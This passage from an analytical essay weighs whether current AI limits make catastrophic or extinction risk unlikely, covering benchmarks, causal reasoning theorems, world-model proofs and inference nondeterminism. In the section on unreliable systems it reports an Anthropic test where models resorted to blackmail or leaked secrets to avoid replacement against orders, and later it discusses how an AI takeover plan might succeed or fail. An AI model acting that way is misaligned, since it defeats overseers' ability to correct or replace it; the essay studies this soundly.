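It is also not certain what the factor measures. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that it is largely a stand-in for the language model's size. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, the older ones would do better at everything, and the analysis would find a strong common factor. That factor would be age, and it would not show that arithmetic and throwing are the same ability. Kearns built a statistical model in which size contributes to several abilities and those abilities determine the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks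 better than Ruan and colleagues' method.

This counts against calling the factor general intelligence, but it weakens Alexander's forecast less. He suspects that AI intelligence depends on how many parameters and how much training data a model has. If size improves most scores, larger models should get better at most of the things that benchmarks measure, whatever one calls the cause. Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using results from models weaker than GPT-3.5. So scores on simple tests provide some information about performance on more complicated work.

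A bigger problem for Alexander is that the method cannot detect a weakness that every model shares. If all 77 models had scored zero on some task, the scores on it would not have varied, and the first component would still have explained nearly 80 percent of the total variance. The limits that sceptics care about are often shared by every model. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, add that high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, are not the same as real-world flexibility.

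Alexander grants that AI is "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, but he expects continued progress to take even its weakest abilities past ours. That would follow if every ability kept improving. But some could level off earlier than others, and a catastrophe might require one of those.

Not knowing where a ceiling lies is also a poor reason to believe there isn't one nearby, since it could be just above GPT-6. Alexander's argument works well against a sceptic who is certain that today's limits will last, because that certainty needs evidence that Alexander finds missing, but it gives much weaker support to anyone who is certain they won't. Yampolskiy would settle the matter by placing the burden of proof on developers, who should have to show that their AI is safe, as the makers of any other product do. He admits that this is a very high standard, and likens it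 to proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone. It may be a sensible rule for deciding what to do when the odds are unknown, but adopting it does not change the odds.

### What a description of the mechanism proves

Many arguments for a ceiling start from a claim about how language models work, such as that they only multiply matrices or only predict the next word, and conclude that there must be things they cannot do. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the same reasoning applied to whether language models have minds, rather than whether they are dangerous.

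One common argument is that a model with a given ability would succeed on every version of a task that calls for it, so a model that fails on some versions probably lacks the ability, and its successes must have another explanation, such as memorised answers. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be good evidence, but a failure may also have a different cause. Language models have often miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and not as separate letters, so the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with an inability to count. People also make mistakes on tasks they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, many people answer two, though they know that it was Noah.

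An argument that a model lacks an ability because of how it works must meet two conditions. The mechanical explanation must be incompatible with the claim that the model has the ability, and it must be the better explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues think that many such arguments fail the first condition. Explaining a person's decision to stand up in terms of nerve cells does not show that the person made no decision. Next-word prediction is also a broad task that includes a great many reasoning tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, a model has to supply the conclusion of a logical argument. A model may fail to learn reasoning from such tasks, but the fact that it was trained to predict the next word does not show that it must fail.

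A bound argument must identify something that AI will fail to do and explain why the failure will continue. "It multiplies matrices" is true of a model whether its answer is right or wrong, so we cannot use it to predict what the model will get wrong. Turing's proof about the halting problem meets the requirement, but "just statistics" comes with no such proof.

Some debunking arguments do work. For example, training on human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain and joy, plausibly explains why a model can describe pain, whether or not it feels any. Grzankowski and colleagues also claim to have shown only that these two kinds of argument are not decisive, not that models can do whatever sceptics doubt.

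The cause of a failure may not matter much, though, to someone who relies on a model. A pharmacy that uses a model to count doses will get the wrong count whether the error comes from tokenization or arithmetic.

### Unreliable systems with authority

In his 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus complains that much of the literature equates AI risk with the risk from superintelligence. In the near term he worried more about "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used. Its danger comes from the number of people who use it and its access to the world, and does not require superintelligence or a desire to hurt anyone. In a June 2025 post, *LLMs*, he writes that no language model wants to kill people, but that one can still give instructions that would be deadly if someone followed them.

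One source of unreliability is distribution shift, as with the X-ray model that relied on hospital watermarks. In a passage quoted by the blog Daily Planet, Marcus cites a June 2025 paper from Apple as evidence that even reasoning models had not overcome this problem. That paper is older than GPT-5, so it cannot establish how badly the models of late 2026 are affected. But the models would have to improve a great deal before the problem stopped mattering, because people also change how they use them.

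A more accurate model can do more harm if people trust it with more decisions and stop checking them. Suppose a company lets a model make 1,000 decisions a month, of which 5 percent are wrong. The staff check every decision, including the 50 wrong ones. The model improves until only 1 percent are wrong, so the company stops checking and gives it 100,000 decisions a month. The model now makes 1,000 errors a month, and nobody is looking for them.

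Dishonest people can also exploit excessive trust in AI. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) describes a con artist who claimed to be a football player for the San Francisco 49ers. His victims checked with a search engine, and its AI confirmed the story because he had spread it across the internet. The article concludes that AI "is not intelligent at all", but the case doesn't support such a broad claim, because a human researcher who trusted the same web pages would have made the same mistake.

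Andrew Rogoyski, a physicist by training who works on AI at the University of Surrey, makes a more careful version of the argument in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, from September 2026. He is most worried by "incomplete intelligences" that pursue narrow objectives and have access to critical infrastructure. They may do harm by accident because they lack the understanding to avoid it. He thinks the most important question is what people allow such systems to control. His main near-term concerns are cyberattacks and economic upheaval. He expects companies impressed by fluent demonstrations to dismiss their workers long before AI can replace them, and to lose knowledge that nobody had written down.

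His example of an incomplete intelligence is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which is a strange choice because a machine that could turn the whole Earth into paperclips would have to defeat every army and master every branch of engineering. Its abilities would be far beyond ours, even though its goal would be foolish. Hospitals and power companies have to worry about a different problem, software that is bad at its job.

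Marcus's word "unreliable" also covers two problems. A system may lack the skill to do what people ask, or it may have the skill but do something else. His June 2025 post discusses a test by Anthropic in which models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal, often against direct orders. At the time, Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. Blackmail takes some competence, and so did the attack on Hugging Face a year later. Better training may fix a lack of skill, but more skill makes disobedience worse. Only the lack of skill is a capability limit, so Marcus's evidence gives less support than it first seems to for the argument that AI is dangerous because it is limited.

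### Narrow software and dangerous equipment

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks people who worry about superintelligence are focusing on the wrong danger. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it acts on the world, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. An intelligence with no peripheral systems can't harm anyone, but a powerful peripheral system is dangerous even when the intelligence behind it is modest or absent. The asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs had no intelligence behind it. Stalin was not superintelligent, but the Soviet security apparatus he controlled killed a million people in two years.

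Sotos calls software that far exceeds people in one or a few fields a "savant". Examples include a pocket calculator and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Bostrom describes a scenario in which a superintelligence designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that malicious people could use savant software to design the microbe and then make it themselves with existing techniques. He believes that many people already have the technical ability to engineer a microbe that could cause a pandemic, and that progress in biology and computing will increase their number.

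He then estimates how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same small chance P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, civilisation survives t years with probability (1 − P)^(N × t). Setting this equal to one half gives the median time that civilisation has left:

t = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, the median time until one of them does so is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more likely to end civilisation than one of the biologists raises the number of possible causes, N, to 3,001 and shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to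 the square of N.

This result depends mostly on assuming that a superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and calculates that it would be equivalent to about 50,000 more biologists. He dismisses this case because he considers 50,000 people with the necessary skill a nearer and more likely prospect. But if we add 50,000 to the original 3,000, his formula gives a median of about 13 years instead of 231. So superintelligence is unimportant only if it is fairly harmless, or if humans are already so dangerous that it would add little to the risk. The figures for N and P are illustrations, and Sotos suspects that one in a million is too low.

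He has a better argument about timing. A superintelligence would by definition excel in nearly every field, including biotechnology, so software that excels in biotechnology cannot arrive later than a superintelligence. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes a similar prediction, that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. But if abilities rise together, as Alexander thinks, one system might gain most of them within a short time, and the narrower systems would then give little warning of a superintelligence.

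Unlike Marcus and Rogoyski, Sotos argues that AI savants are dangerous because they are good at something. A program that kept making mistakes about viruses would be of little use to a bioterrorist. Unreliability therefore protects people against some forms of misuse, even though it harms the patients and customers of those who trust the program. Sotos also recommends restricting access to dangerous equipment, a defence that does not depend on what AI can or cannot do. Even a brilliant machine could not instantly obtain seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, and the delay would give people time to stop it.

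### From serious harm to extinction

Marcus and Rogoyski have good evidence that flawed systems can do serious damage, but extinction would take much more. A system that fails by accident does not usually resist the people repairing the damage, such as engineers restoring a power grid that a faulty program shut down. To kill everyone, an accident would have to set off something people could not stop, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, and the RAND researchers' constraints would still apply. Smaller failures might also accumulate until societies could no longer recover, but that separate claim needs its own evidence.

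Rogoyski says cyberattacks could do enormous financial damage without threatening humanity's existence, since large parts of the world are only loosely connected to advanced AI or even to the internet. He also doubts that AI will conquer anyone soon, and thinks it is more likely to prove an expensive disappointment. AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, and he thinks cutting off one of these would stop it in most scenarios.

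Marcus is just as dismissive of the extreme scenarios. According to the Taipei Times (2023), he was not especially concerned about extinction, "at least for now", because nobody had described a concrete way it could happen. After Coxon's warning, Marcus (2026) told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* not to worry about extinction by 2030, and complained that the constant focus on such fantasies had made AI's real harms worse. But he expects AI to cost human lives and considers self-regulation by the industry inadequate, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

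On superintelligence, Marcus and Rogoyski are closer to Pinker and Newport than to Yampolskiy and Alexander. They agree with the sceptics that current AI has deep weaknesses and that these make a machine takeover unlikely in the near future. Pinker does take cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously. Someone could accept everything Marcus writes about defective agents and still believe that the limits of present AI rule out extinction for some years. Marcus and Rogoyski disagree about what to do about mediocre AI. Marcus wants open-ended agents off the market until somebody can fix them, while Rogoyski fears that a backlash could also halt the specialised systems he thinks might help to cure cancer.

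## Does learning from correlations prevent causal reasoning?

The complaint that AI is "just statistics" identifies a specific failure only in a narrower form, which has mathematical support. The narrower claim is that a system that learns only association (what tends to occur together) cannot predict the result of an intervention (what would happen if someone changed something). If that is true of AI, it counts against the extreme scenarios, because a plan depends on accurate predictions of what each action will cause.

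The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, did the most to develop the mathematics of causal reasoning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argued that machine learning worked almost entirely by statistics, and that this severely limited what it could do, even in theory. Evolution took millions of years to give eagles superb eyes, while humans learned to build eyeglasses and telescopes within about a thousand years. Pearl attributed the difference to humans' ability to imagine changes to the world before making them. He wrote that no learning machine then in use could answer a question about an intervention it had not met before, such as what would happen if a government banned cigarettes. He also argued that a better training objective would not help as long as the system learned only from observed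 data.

In the same month, *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gave the example of children's height and vocabulary, which rise together. A neural network can easily learn this correlation, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing up causes both, or that learning new words does not make a child taller. Marcus limited his claim to deep learning "thus far", and some of his examples have dated. Language models now easily answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, on which he thought deep learning had little to offer. Pearl's claim is less likely to become outdated, because it rests on a theory of what can be learned from any amount of data.

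### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

Association, P(y | x), is the probability of y in cases where x happens to hold. For example, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y under an intervention, in which someone sets x regardless of what would normally have determined it. The shop's records do not show what would happen if it doubled its prices, because it may have raised them in the past only when demand was unusually strong, and customers might react differently at another time.

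Counterfactuals, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concern the probability that y would have occurred under x, when in fact x′ and y′ occurred. For example, someone who took an aspirin and lost a headache may wonder whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

The answers can differ sharply. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which patients who take a certain drug survive more often than those who do not, by 43 percentage points. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if they gave it to nobody. The drug looks good in the records because doctors have been giving it to the patients it helps. The counterfactual answer confirms this, since only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they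 had taken the drug.

A simpler example shows why more data does not solve the problem. In world A, X is a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y copies X. In world B, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y. An observer in either world sees two zeros half the time and two ones half the time, so even a billion observations would not reveal which world it is. The difference shows only when someone sets X by hand, because Y then copies X in world A but still follows the hidden coin in world B.

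| Question | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| X happens to be 1. What is the chance that Y is 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Someone sets X to 1. What is the chance that Y is 1? | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both came up 1. What is the chance that Y would still have been 1 if someone had set X to 0? | 0 | 1 |

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical of structural causal models. Such a model consists of some hidden variables with their probabilities, and a rule for each visible variable that computes it from other variables. In almost every such model, the three levels remain distinct. Complete knowledge of the associations leaves some questions about interventions open, and complete knowledge of the interventions leaves some counterfactual questions open. "Almost every" here means that if you picked a model at random from any smooth distribution, the chance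 of picking an exception would be zero.

Associations alone are never enough to determine the effects of every intervention, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also points out. For any world in which some variables depend on others, one can construct a second world that produces exactly the same observations but in which a single hidden variable sets everything, as in world B. If no variable depends on another, one can add a dependence that the observations do not reveal.

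Even perfect experiments leave some questions open. A treatment could save half of all patients, who would have died without it, and kill the other half, who would have lived. In a clinical trial, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients would survive, just as they would if the treatment did nothing. The trial therefore can't show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

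*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) estimates how much information about interventions is missing from associations. In one family of worlds with n variables, a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about associations, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². Doubling the number of variables therefore requires about four times as much information. Unlimited observation would not supply the missing information. This is a worst case, and the worlds were built to be difficult.

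Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that nobody can infer causes from observations. People do it by adding assumptions. Suppose that the severity of an illness, Z, affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and that nothing else affects both. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where the sum runs over the levels of severity. In other words, one compares treated and untreated patients who are equally ill, then averages the results according to how common each level is. The data cannot confirm that severity is the only common cause, so that assumption has to come from knowledge of medicine.

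### What counts as observation

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, still draws Pearl's conclusion. It describes language models as "provably restricted to Level 1 inference" and attributes any causal reasoning they seem to do to regularities in their training data. But the theorem covers only a learner whose sole information is a passive record of the variables in question. There are two reasons to doubt that a modern AI system fits that description.

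Training text includes reports of other people's experiments. Suppose a laboratory report describes how somebody set X to 1 forty times, and Y came up 1 in nineteen of them. A model that learns from the report has strong evidence that it is not dealing with world A, even though it did not run the experiment itself. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental data for someone who only reads it. Accounts of debugging software also record what somebody changed and what happened next.

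A language model does learn correlations, but they are correlations between words, and some of those words describe interventions. This does not give the model all the causal knowledge it might need, because it cannot read the results of experiments that nobody has done. Many causal claims in print are also wrong, or rest on the same misleading comparisons as the drug records.

The other reason is that agents act. An agent that could set X ten times could soon determine which world it was in, because in world B the chance of Y coming up 1 every time is 1 in 1,024. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, and Pearl acknowledged in 2018 that AI planners learn about interventions by trying out actions. A programming agent that changes a line of code and reruns the tests is doing an experiment. Pearl's barrier may therefore not apply to a system that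 can act, even if it applies to a model that only reads text.

Learning by acting does not guarantee causal understanding, however. Marcus described a system that had learned the video game Breakout by playing it, and so by intervening, but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. An agent can practise crashing a test program many times, but some interventions, such as starting a war, are too slow, expensive or conspicuous to practise.

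### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system can learn to experiment without doing any experiments during training. They built a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A neural network learned only by imitating the expert's recorded actions.

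In every training record, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D was on the strongest route to E, and in the hardest version D was the best variable to change. The network had to discover this by experiment and then use it, and it earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied only on correlations. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and the network experimented on the right five even when that combination was new to it.

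The network still needed to intervene during the test, which is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. It had used passive data to learn a method for finding causes, and it found the causes themselves by acting.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, say colour or shape. The model then had to experiment and discover that texture mattered. It succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples for how well they worked when the answer was one of the two familiar features.

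These were small worlds, with few variables, no feedback loops and a short list of possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to learn more reliable causal strategies than models that only watch. Their results show that passive training can produce a general causal strategy, but not how well a model can investigate an economy or a disease.

### What a robust agent must have learned

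In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that adapts to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

To see why, suppose that in the two-coin example a ticket costs 75 cents and pays a dollar if Y is 1. When X happens to be 1, the ticket is a good buy in both worlds. When someone has forced X to be 1, buying the ticket gains 25 cents on average in world A and loses 25 cents on average in world B. An agent that decides well must then buy the ticket in A and refuse it in B, so anyone watching its choices can tell which world it is in. If X is forced only some of the time, an observer can work out the probabilities more exactly by finding the proportion of forced cases at which the agent changes its decision. Richens and Everitt's proof uses these switching points to reconstruct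 the causal links and probabilities behind everything that affects the agent's payoff.

The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect its surroundings. This is true of a diagnosis or a forecast, but not of a game of chess.
- The best decision depends on how the surroundings behave.
- The agent does nearly as well as possible under every shift that resets variables without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of such shifts.
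- The result holds for almost all tasks. The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on the average payoff.

If the agent falls slightly short of the best decisions, the reconstructed model contains slight errors and may miss weak causal links.

This result supports Pearl in one respect, though people sometimes take it as an answer to him. He wrote in 2018 that robustness requires a causal model, and Richens and Everitt proved a version of that claim. The theorem does not show that any existing system is robust enough for us to conclude that it has a causal model. If a system's training gave it no causal information, the theorem implies that the system would fail under some of these shifts.

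A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings and who can follow instructions to achieve several goals in sequence. A world model here means the probability of each possible next state after each possible action. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment.

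The proof works by giving the agent a choice. For example, a robot might have to push a door that opens on some unknown share of pushes. Before it begins, it must choose one of two goals: the door opens more than 30 times in 100 pushes, or it opens 30 times or fewer. A competent robot picks the likelier one. By changing the number 30 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, an observer can work out how often the door opens, even if the robot's program contains no explicit model of the door.

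Let P be the true probability of some result, n the number of goals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the model of an agent that can manage 5 goals in a row could be off by as much as 0.37, which is too inaccurate to be much use. The maximum error falls to about 0.11 with 51 goals and about 0.05 with 201. So an agent that can carry out long plans must contain an accurate model of what its actions do. Richens and colleagues also proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action.

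This theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, the number of states is finite, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that simpler goals are enough for the proof. But the original assumption that every state can be reached from every other rules out irreversible events such as extinction.

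An agent's model can also be inaccurate about rare events. If something happens 1 percent of the time, the agent with 51 goals could misjudge its probability by 2 percentage points, twice the true figure. An agent can therefore be very capable in ordinary conditions without having learned what happens in unusual ones. Present agents complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, which suggests they contain a fair model of how software responds to changes. This success is much weaker evidence that they could predict how governments would respond to an attack.

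### Evidence that models recite or take shortcuts

The strongest contrary view is that language models repeat causal knowledge but cannot extend it. Zečević and colleagues (2023), who call the models "causal parrots", argue that a model learns that sentences such as "altitude affects temperature" are common, which is a correlation between statements about causes. Lampinen and colleagues quote a related paper's conclusion that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". This view would explain why models answer familiar causal questions well, and it predicts that they will answer unfamiliar ones badly.

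Jin and colleagues (2023) designed a test called Corr2Cause in which knowing facts about the world does not help. Each problem lists the correlations among a few variables with names like A, B and C, and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then A and B must both cause C. On a set of more than 200,000 problems, 17 language models did little better than chance. Further training on such problems raised their scores, but they failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

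That is good evidence of memorised patterns, but only in models from 2023, which predate systems that write out long chains of reasoning. The test also measures formal deduction, which many people who understand everyday causes would find difficult. There is less evidence on newer models. *The Causal Description Gap* describes recent benchmark results on causal reasoning as uneven, which suggests that models have some ability but not a general skill.

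Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits had learned the physical law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics. But the force law implied by its answers made no physical sense, and it varied from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned separate shortcuts that were good enough for predicting orbits.

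The orbit experiment shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence of a causal model, which agrees with what Richens and colleagues found for agents that consider only the next step. If a task can be done well without a model of the underlying mechanism, training on that task may not produce one. The experiment cannot show what a language model with tools understands, because the orbit model never acted on anything and was not trained on physics books.

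### Rules that were missing from the training data

A related argument is that neural networks can only interpolate, or fill in answers between the examples they were trained on. Marcus supported it with experiments from 1997, in which he trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary. Networks trained only on even numbers copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, copying 15 as 14, for example. In 2018 he wrote that this inability to go beyond the training examples was the main reason to look for other methods.

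Gray's March 2026 preprint, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, reports a counterexample. The task was to predict how a row of ones and zeros changes over time. In the simplest version, each cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns. If that pattern is 111, the answer is 1, but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. A method that judges by similarity therefore gets it wrong, as Gray proved for several standard methods.

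The withheld answer still affected later rows, so if the transformer guessed it wrongly, some of its predictions for those rows were wrong too, and training corrected them. In short training runs, the transformer recovered the missing answer in only 8 of 80 attempts. Gray then trained it for longer on patterns that had failed at first, and it succeeded in 47 of 60 attempts. With a rule that used five cells and had 8 of its 32 patterns withheld, the transformer succeeded in all ten runs, but in none when it predicted only one step ahead.

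In a second experiment, the transformer had to identify a pair of numerical operations that it had never seen together. On the four pairs that Gray analysed most closely, it was right between 28 and 73 percent of the time, while the simpler methods were right at most 18 percent of the time.

Gray's results contradict the claim that transformers cannot, even in principle, learn a rule that is missing from their examples. Gray does not claim more than this. The experiments used two-layer networks on artificial tasks, and they do not show that large language models learn this way from ordinary text. The proof that similarity fails covers only the odd-or-even rule. The capacity is also unreliable, since many runs failed.

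The result is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Gray checked that two steps of the row's history are always enough to determine the missing answer, so the information was in the data and the transformer had to find it. A better learner can overcome that kind of difficulty. In the two-coin example, the data don't contain the needed information, so even a better learner would need an experiment, a report of one, or an assumption.

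### Which plans a causal weakness would spoil

Suppose the sceptics are right that present AI systems can predict the effects only of actions that people have described or that the systems have tried themselves. This would be a serious handicap in carrying out a plan with many steps in an unprecedented situation. There are no records of how armies, markets and frightened populations respond to an AI seizing power, and the AI could not rehearse a takeover at full scale. An error about one step would disrupt the next. The AI might recover by watching what happened and adjusting, but each failed step would give people another chance to notice and stop it. So for sudden, unprecedented takeovers, a causal weakness supports premise 3 of a bound argument, although it makes such takeovers unreliable rather than impossible.

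Weak causal reasoning offers much less protection against harms that follow known patterns. Criminals and investigators have described in detail which lies work on fraud victims, and security researchers publish both methods of attacking software and the results. An AI can learn these interventions by reading about them. When published accounts don't cover an attack on software, an agent can experiment for itself because the feedback is quick. A person misusing an AI can also supply whatever causal understanding it lacks. And weak causal reasoning doesn't protect against errors like those of the X-ray model, because it causes them.

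Developers also have strong commercial reasons to remove this weakness, because customers want agents that cope with unfamiliar conditions. If Richens and Everitt's assumptions hold even roughly, an agent that copes with enough such conditions will have learned a causal model, whether or not anyone intended it to.

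## Can a deterministic machine do what nobody foresaw?

Fortnow's argument that computers don't want anything starts from the idea that a computer only follows instructions, which many people find reassuring. So does the common remark that AI is deterministic and therefore cannot surprise its makers. That remark combines three claims: that the same input always gives the same output, that a machine does only what somebody programmed it to do, and that it has no will. Each needs its own evidence and would rule out different harms.

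### Same input, same output

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a 73 percent chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The random numbers for the draw usually come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Turing (1950) remarked in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because choices based on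 the digits of π would have a similar effect.

At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a rule called greedy decoding. This rule involves no randomness, but the output still varies in practice because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and doing them in a different order slightly changes the scores. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

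Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the variation in output to batching. A server handles requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. Engineers had often blamed the many processors inside the chip, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The server would produce exactly the same output given exactly the same set of requests, but a user cannot control how many other people are using the service at that moment.

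To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The lab then replaced the routines that did the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

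The variation can affect accuracy as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percent with a common 16-bit number format, but hardly varied with 32 bits. Du, Khan and colleagues found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) that switching between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware was enough to change a model's output.

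The same input gives the same output, provided "input" includes the batch, the hardware and the number format. Most people who use an AI service control none of these. Even perfect repeatability would not limit the harm an AI could do, because an answer can be the same every time and still be one that nobody expected.

### What the programmer orders

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". The objection named after her is that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do, but Alan Turing points out in a footnote that her sentence does not contain the word "only". He thought the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that machines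 could do more, but did not show that they couldn't.

Turing answered the objection by saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. If that were so, anyone who learned the rules of chess could play it perfectly. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-digit number and returned another within two seconds. Although he had specified every step, he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

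Turing expected critics to say that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises. That may be fair in an argument about creativity, but it doesn't matter much in one about risk, because something can cause unforeseen harm without being creative, as when a bridge collapses and surprises its engineers.

Lovelace's sentence describes machines that learn even less accurately. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected its teacher to know very little about what went on inside it but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. AI developers are now in roughly the teacher's position. They write a training program and choose the data and the objective, such as predicting the next token or earning a reward. Gradient descent then sets the weights. The developers do not write separate instructions for tasks such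 as explaining tax law or getting past a firewall.

The training program does exactly what its programmers specified, but their instructions amount to "find weights that score well". Very different sets of weights may score equally well in training but behave differently elsewhere. The X-ray model that relied on hospital watermarks had scored well on its objective, though nobody had programmed it to use watermarks. Developers can influence a model's behaviour by testing it and training it further, but they discover much of that behaviour only after training, as its users do.

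### What Rice's theorem forbids

Even with a tiny program, it can be hard for developers to work out what it will do by examining its code before they run it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a Turing machine with five working states and only ten rules. It starts with a blank tape and stops after 47,176,870 steps, a number nobody could guess by reading the rules.

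Rice's theorem, which Fortnow also used, shows that the difficulty is general. Except in trivial cases, no single method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way.

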